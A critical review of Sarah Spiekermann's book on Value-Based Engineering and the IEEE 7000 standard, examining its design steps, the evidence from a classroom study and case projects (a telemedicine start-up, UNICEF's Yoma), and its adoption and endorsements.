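In the book's second chapter, a simple threat analysis is the normal way to translate EVRs, but in her 2021 article Spiekermann reserved risk analysis for especially sensitive values. She compared using it for quick access to shop staff with firing cannons at sparrows. A team would instead show stakeholders an early prototype and ask how the app could best help them reach someone. She presented this use of prototypes as an option that the standard's design processes lacked.

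A threat analysis can reveal that the help button fails when all the staff are busy, but it is less likely than a prototype test to reveal that customers would rather have a map. Spiekermann and Winkler's 2020 article combines light risk analysis with prototypes that real users test, which seems better than either alone. It also recommends creating personas at this stage for indirect stakeholders, such as the doctors whose recommendations fill the database. The doctors might want to stay anonymous, while patients might want to know who is judging the specialists.

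The third route is a full impact assessment for values that need special protection. Spiekermann's examples are security in banking, reliability in financial trading and patient safety in medical devices. Spiekermann and Winkler would also use it for the start-up's health data, which EU law treats as sensitive and protects with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide income. They require the assessment where harm to someone's life or health is reasonably likely, even if no law does.

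The team begins the assessment by asking how each group of stakeholders would be harmed if the system failed to meet the EVR, for instance if patients' records became public, and sets a level of protection accordingly. It then decides which threats are realistic and chooses controls strong enough for that level. Engineers record and sign off on the remaining risk. Security specialists can sometimes calculate how likely an attack is, but Spiekermann and Winkler accept a simple judgement of "realistic or not" for values that are harder to quantify. This keeps the method usable, but it also lets an optimistic team dismiss a threat too easily.

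This route is expensive, because an organisation may have to build the system from scratch and move its existing systems onto the new infrastructure. IEEE 7000 has its own process for ethical risk-based design but, according to Spiekermann, does not recommend this third route. A firm could therefore comply with the standard and still do less than Spiekermann recommends for cases where the potential harm is greatest.

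### What the firm records and publishes

The Value Register records the chains from values to requirements, along with the leaders' signatures and the engineers' decisions about risk. Spiekermann and Winkler also want it to name the stakeholders who took part and show where they disagreed about a value quality or an EVR. Auditors can use it to reconstruct why the firm built the system as it did, and a new manager can see which objections the team overruled.

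The public gets a much shorter document, the Ethical Policy Statement, which summarises the core values a firm has prioritised for one product. Spiekermann distinguishes it from marketing slogans and general promises of corporate responsibility because it comes out of work on a concrete system. Spiekermann and Winkler drafted one for the start-up, committing the company to a help desk where any patient could get online advice and a reliable referral, regardless of money or insurance. They also committed it to keep improving the accuracy and trustworthiness of its recommendations, and wrote that it "cares about the privacy of its patients".

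The promise of equal access is specific enough for a patient to complain if the company breaks it, but the sentence on privacy could appear in almost any company's advertising. The draft also leaves out the stakeholders' worry that ratings would make doctors compete with each other. Outsiders who read only the statement learn the firm's goals, but not what it decided to risk. Publishing parts of the register would help the public check, though firms may fear helping competitors or attackers.

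### After launch

Once the product is on the market, Spiekermann and Winkler want the firm to gather feedback from indirect stakeholders as well as users. Besides asking whether the product is pleasant to use, the firm should check whether its controls work, whether it ranked the values well and whether new harms have appeared.

Spiekermann's example of such a harm is Facebook's "like" button, which turned out to encourage envy. Under VBE, the company would add avoiding envy to its priorities, analyse the concept, write new EVRs and derive system requirements from them. One requirement might be to hide how many likes other people receive, although Spiekermann does not propose a specific remedy.

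Spiekermann says in an endnote that IEEE 7000 does not elaborate on this stage well. ISO/IEC/IEEE lists five processes, from exploring the concept to managing transparency, and none is specifically for the period after launch.

The book's addition is sensible, but it relies on the firm being willing to act on bad news. A feature that makes people envious may also keep them coming back, and then the firm profits from the harm it is supposed to correct. Spiekermann doesn't say how much envy there should be before a firm reopens the design, or who could force a reluctant company to do it. A firm could commit to thresholds before launch, but only for harms it had foreseen.

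## How the method has been tested and the book received

Most published evidence on VBE comes from the stage before anyone builds the product, although Spiekermann wants firms to keep checking it after launch. The evidence mainly shows how many values and harms people can name using the three moral questions. The largest test took place at Spiekermann's own institute.

### The classroom study

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, report on 71 master's students in information systems, each of whom worked on one of three products. Twelve planned a bike courier app, 24 a fictitious smart teddy bear, and 35 worked in 18 teams on the Viennese telemedicine platform. Each team counts once, so the averages come from 54 students or teams.

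The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, then wrote a product roadmap based on technical trends, competitors and what users might need. After six hours of teaching on the three moral theories, they analysed the same product again by answering the three moral questions in turn and suggesting features in response.

Coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories. They ignored repeats, so a student who had already mentioned privacy in the roadmap got no credit for it in the ethical analysis.

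| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Ethical analysis (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Ideas about values | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Classes of value covered, such as technical or social | 2.09 | 4.30 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.33 | 4.94 |

Originality measures how rare an idea was. A score of 0.30 means that, on average, 70% of those working on the same product had the same idea.

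Technical values such as IT security and ease of use made up 62% of the students' value ideas in the roadmaps but less than 5% in the ethical analysis, where about half of the ideas concerned individuals. They worried that couriers would feel exhausted and powerless, and that a child who constantly played with a digital toy would become less creative.

Spiekermann gives similar figures in the book's second chapter. She writes that roadmaps cover four to seven values, while people using the ethical frameworks find 16 to 19 values and about ten harms each. But the telemedicine roadmaps averaged 7.7 values, and those figures are per team, not per person.

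The 2022 article on VBE contains a more serious error. Spiekermann and Winkler cite an earlier version of the study for the claim that VBE detects "10 times more" harm than ordinary development. The published results do not support that ratio, because VBE identified ten harms and the roadmaps contained none.

### What the comparison can prove

The difference in instructions makes the zero less surprising. For the roadmaps, students were asked about technology, competitors and users, while the ethical instructions explicitly included harms. Students who left harms out of their roadmaps might have listed several if asked.

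Still, roadmaps were a reasonable baseline because many companies plan with them. Bednar and Spiekermann cite a survey in which 89% of product managers said they maintained one. The result should concern any firm that plans only with roadmaps.

The threefold increase in value ideas came over three rounds of ethical analysis. The first, on benefits and harms, produced 9.33 new value ideas on average, less than twice the 5.39 from the roadmap. The rest came from two further rounds, by which time the students had also had more teaching and several more weeks to think about the product.

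Counting each idea only once makes the result for quantity more conservative, because repeats are not counted for the ethical analysis. But it probably inflates the result for originality, because common ideas such as IT security had often appeared in the roadmap already, and removing them from the ethical analysis leaves rarer ideas.

Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that the fixed order weakens the statistical comparison. They add that they want to supplement roadmaps, not replace them. This is a reasonable answer for a firm deciding whether to hold a second session, because the students found many new things in theirs.

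The study doesn't show that moral philosophy made the difference. To test that, it would have needed a group that had as much extra time and teaching but listed benefits and harms without using the theories. A comparison with Value Sensitive Design would also have helped, since designers using that method already consider harms and indirect stakeholders.

The setting is another reason for caution. Spiekermann developed the method, Bednar was her doctoral student, and the participants received course credit and later took an exam on both tasks. The students had an incentive to show they had learned what their teachers wanted. Bednar and Spiekermann also concede that experienced managers might respond differently, although these students had substantial training in business and computing.

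Finally, the study measures how many ideas people had and how unusual the ideas were, but not whether they were useful. A team with 18 ideas about values may understand its product better than a team with five, or the extra ideas may be trivial.

### What each theory contributed

The students' ethical analyses produced 1,471 implications. In a companion paper about them, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann argue that teams should use the three theories together.

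Utilitarianism produced the most ideas and covered a wide range of values. Virtue ethics added 5.94 new value ideas per student or team, and duty ethics added 2.50. Duty ethics mostly confirmed values that students had already named, with an emphasis on social ones. Its count was low partly because it came last and values already named did not count again.

The virtue round produced 44 of the 47 virtues that the coders identified, but students were supposed to look for virtues in that round, so the examples are better evidence of its value than the count. Bednar and Spiekermann ask whether doctors would become jealous of higher-ranked colleagues, and whether a child used to a digital companion would have less courage without it. People could easily miss such effects if they thought only about costs and benefits.

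Batya Friedman and David Hendry, two leading VSD researchers, think a project can use any ethical theory to look for values. Bednar and Spiekermann reply that a team relying on one theory will miss some. Their data partly support this, since nearly half of the new value ideas came after the utilitarian round. But nobody knows how many of those ideas the students would have had if they had spent the same time considering benefits and harms again.

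All three theories failed to draw the students' attention to the environment. The only environmental value they identified was a greener city in which bikes replaced motor vehicles for deliveries. They overlooked the electronic waste from smart teddy bears and the emissions from the AI functions they had proposed. Bednar and Spiekermann cannot tell whether the theories or their own instructions caused this.

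This is a practical problem because leaders who follow IEEE 7000 are supposed to consider the environment when they rank values. If the search has found no environmental values, they have none to rank. Adding a separate question about nature, or a stakeholder representative who speaks for it, would be a simple remedy.

### Criticism that people ignore

The students largely disregarded their own criticisms when deciding whether to invest in the product. In the dissertation *Bridging ethics and technology design* (2023), Bednar sees this as a sign of a "pro-technology innovation bias".

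For VBE, this is a bigger problem than any weakness in how the coders counted ideas. A firm will abandon a harmful project only if someone takes the listed harms seriously. A founder who has already raised capital has much stronger reasons to stay optimistic than the students, who had no money or career at stake.

Searching for harms can still be worthwhile if it improves the design. For example, concern about exhausted couriers could lead to a limit on their shifts even if no one considers stopping the project. The students proposed such improvements but did not build them, so the study can't show whether a company would carry them out.

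### The telemedicine platform

The telemedicine start-up is the best-documented project, but it overlaps with the classroom study. Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar (2019), in *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, report that the "stakeholders" were master's students who imagined being patients, doctors and others. They worked in 18 pairs after hearing the chief executive present the business, as did the third group in the classroom study. The project therefore illustrates the method but does not provide separate evidence for it.

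The exercise did go beyond the company's own thinking. The start-up had listed 12 values in its business material, with an emphasis on efficiency, convenience and better health through access to good specialists. The students came up with 93, which the researchers sorted into 14 groups. (Chapter 2 of the book says 13.)

Trust was the most important value after health. Students feared that the platform's doctors would change often and might misdiagnose people they had never met in person. The company's main selling point is its recommendations, and the students thought patients would trust the recommended specialists more if the company explained how it chose them.

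Real patients might have raised other values. Spiekermann and colleagues say that a proper consultation should include chronically ill people, rural doctors, insurers and doctors who dislike video consultations. Students with an average age of about 25 would have to guess at the concerns of a chronically ill pensioner, and VBE is supposed to replace such guesswork. In chapter 2, Spiekermann attributes the 93 values to "stakeholders" without mentioning that they were students.

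The project also showed that a firm has to start early. The company had only a prototype website and no operations yet, but Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that VBE came too late, because the business purpose was already fixed and management was not very willing to change it. If VBE can come too late for a start-up without customers, it can easily influence a product only for a short period. Founders would have to begin before they wrote a business plan, when they may have little money for a Value Lead.

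### Yoma

Spiekermann's team had more influence on Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people in Africa. Participants named 56 values, which the team sorted into ten groups. As a result, Yoma changed from an AI-driven system for recording young people's talents into a community platform where they could support each other, according to *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* (Jordanova-Duda, 2022), an article in the German engineering weekly VDI nachrichten.

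Yoma is the clearest published example of Value-Based Engineering changing a product's purpose. Its chief technology officer, Lohan Spies, told Spiekermann in a 2021 interview that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". He said he would use it again, particularly because it put stakeholders ahead of the usual "founder-mentality".

The 80% figure is one person's impression of the design process, given to the method's creator, and does not mean that the platform became 80% better. To show that the change helped young people, UNICEF would need evidence, for example, that more of them found training or work than would have with the original system. WU Vienna reports that a UNICEF project associated with the method won the Living Standards Award in 2023, but an award does not measure the effect on users.

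### msg Plaut's workshops

A third case comes from outside the university. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, head of requirements engineering at the Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut, describes how the firm applied the standard for a large private education provider. The client wanted new software for running its business, including an AI assistant, and msg Plaut held a series of workshops to find ethical problems early.

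Schröder says the workshops let the team question the business model as well as the software. They also helped build trust with the works council, which represents employees. The client valued the workshops as a place to raise worries and wishes. This is a realistic benefit, since employees who fear a new system may resist it or use it badly.

Schröder does not name any values that the workshops uncovered or any feature that changed because of them. Msg Plaut was still developing the software at the time of the interview, so it was too soon to say whether employees would accept it. As the supplier, the company has an interest in presenting the work as a success.

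None of these projects tested the book as a guide. The telemedicine team worked from a 2019 draft of IEEE 7000, Spies gave his interview two years before the book came out, and Schröder mentions only the standard. Spiekermann and her colleagues were closely involved in the first two cases. It is still unclear whether an ordinary project team could carry out VBE with only the book.

### Training and adoption

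Most of the available figures on adoption concern training. According to WU Vienna, more than 250 of its students have learned the method since 2021 in a master's programme in the digital economy. The national standards body, Austrian Standards, certified 43 professionals in the first nine months of the "VBE Ambassador" programme. The VBE Academy, a Viennese company, offers a one-day introduction, the Ambassador course and a more advanced qualification.

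These numbers show that some people want to learn VBE, though mostly in Vienna. They do not measure how many graduates have used it at work. The certificates apply to people, so employing an Ambassador does not show that a company's products meet any ethical standard.

WU Vienna also says that BMW successfully tested the standard, but gives no details of what BMW built or changed. It adds that the City of Vienna included the standard in its 2023 strategy agenda. This could matter more in the long run than BMW's test if it led Vienna to require IEEE 7000 from its software suppliers, because firms would then have a commercial reason to use it. Spiekermann wants the EU and the OECD to adopt the standard alongside their principles for AI.

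The publisher evidently expects further interest in the book. De Gruyter brought out Spiekermann's German edition, with 215 pages, on 28 November 2025.

### Endorsements and criticism

Spiekermann's book opens with eight enthusiastic endorsements. The roboticist Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University praises it for connecting theory with practice. Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, calls it a starting point for engineers who want to act as responsible citizens, if necessary against their employers' demand for profit.

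Four of the eight had worked with Spiekermann on the standard, and she thanks all four in the preface. Lee Barford shaped much of its ethical content, Ali Hessami chaired the working group, and Konstantinos Karachalios headed the IEEE Standards Association. Lewis Gray, a software consultant, reviewed parts of the book before publication and expects it to "revolutionize the systems development industry". The four have relevant expertise, but they were helping to promote a project they had contributed to. None of the eight describes using the book on a product.

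A search found no independent reviews of the book. The bookseller Schweitzer Online reprints endorsements under the heading "Reviews / Votes", so customers could mistake them for reviews.

Apart from the doubts about military use and Scheler's ethics, much of the specific criticism of VBE comes from its own developers. Spiekermann and Winkler admit that applying it to an existing system requires heavy investment, because the analysis often changes the idea of the product and leads to a new technical architecture.

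In her interview with Jordanova-Duda, Spiekermann replies that ethical development takes only a little more effort, especially at the beginning, and that companies later spend less on lawyers and suffer less damage to their reputation.

This reply helps only firms that start early enough. The article also gives no costs for Yoma or any other project, so a manager can't compare them with the expected savings.
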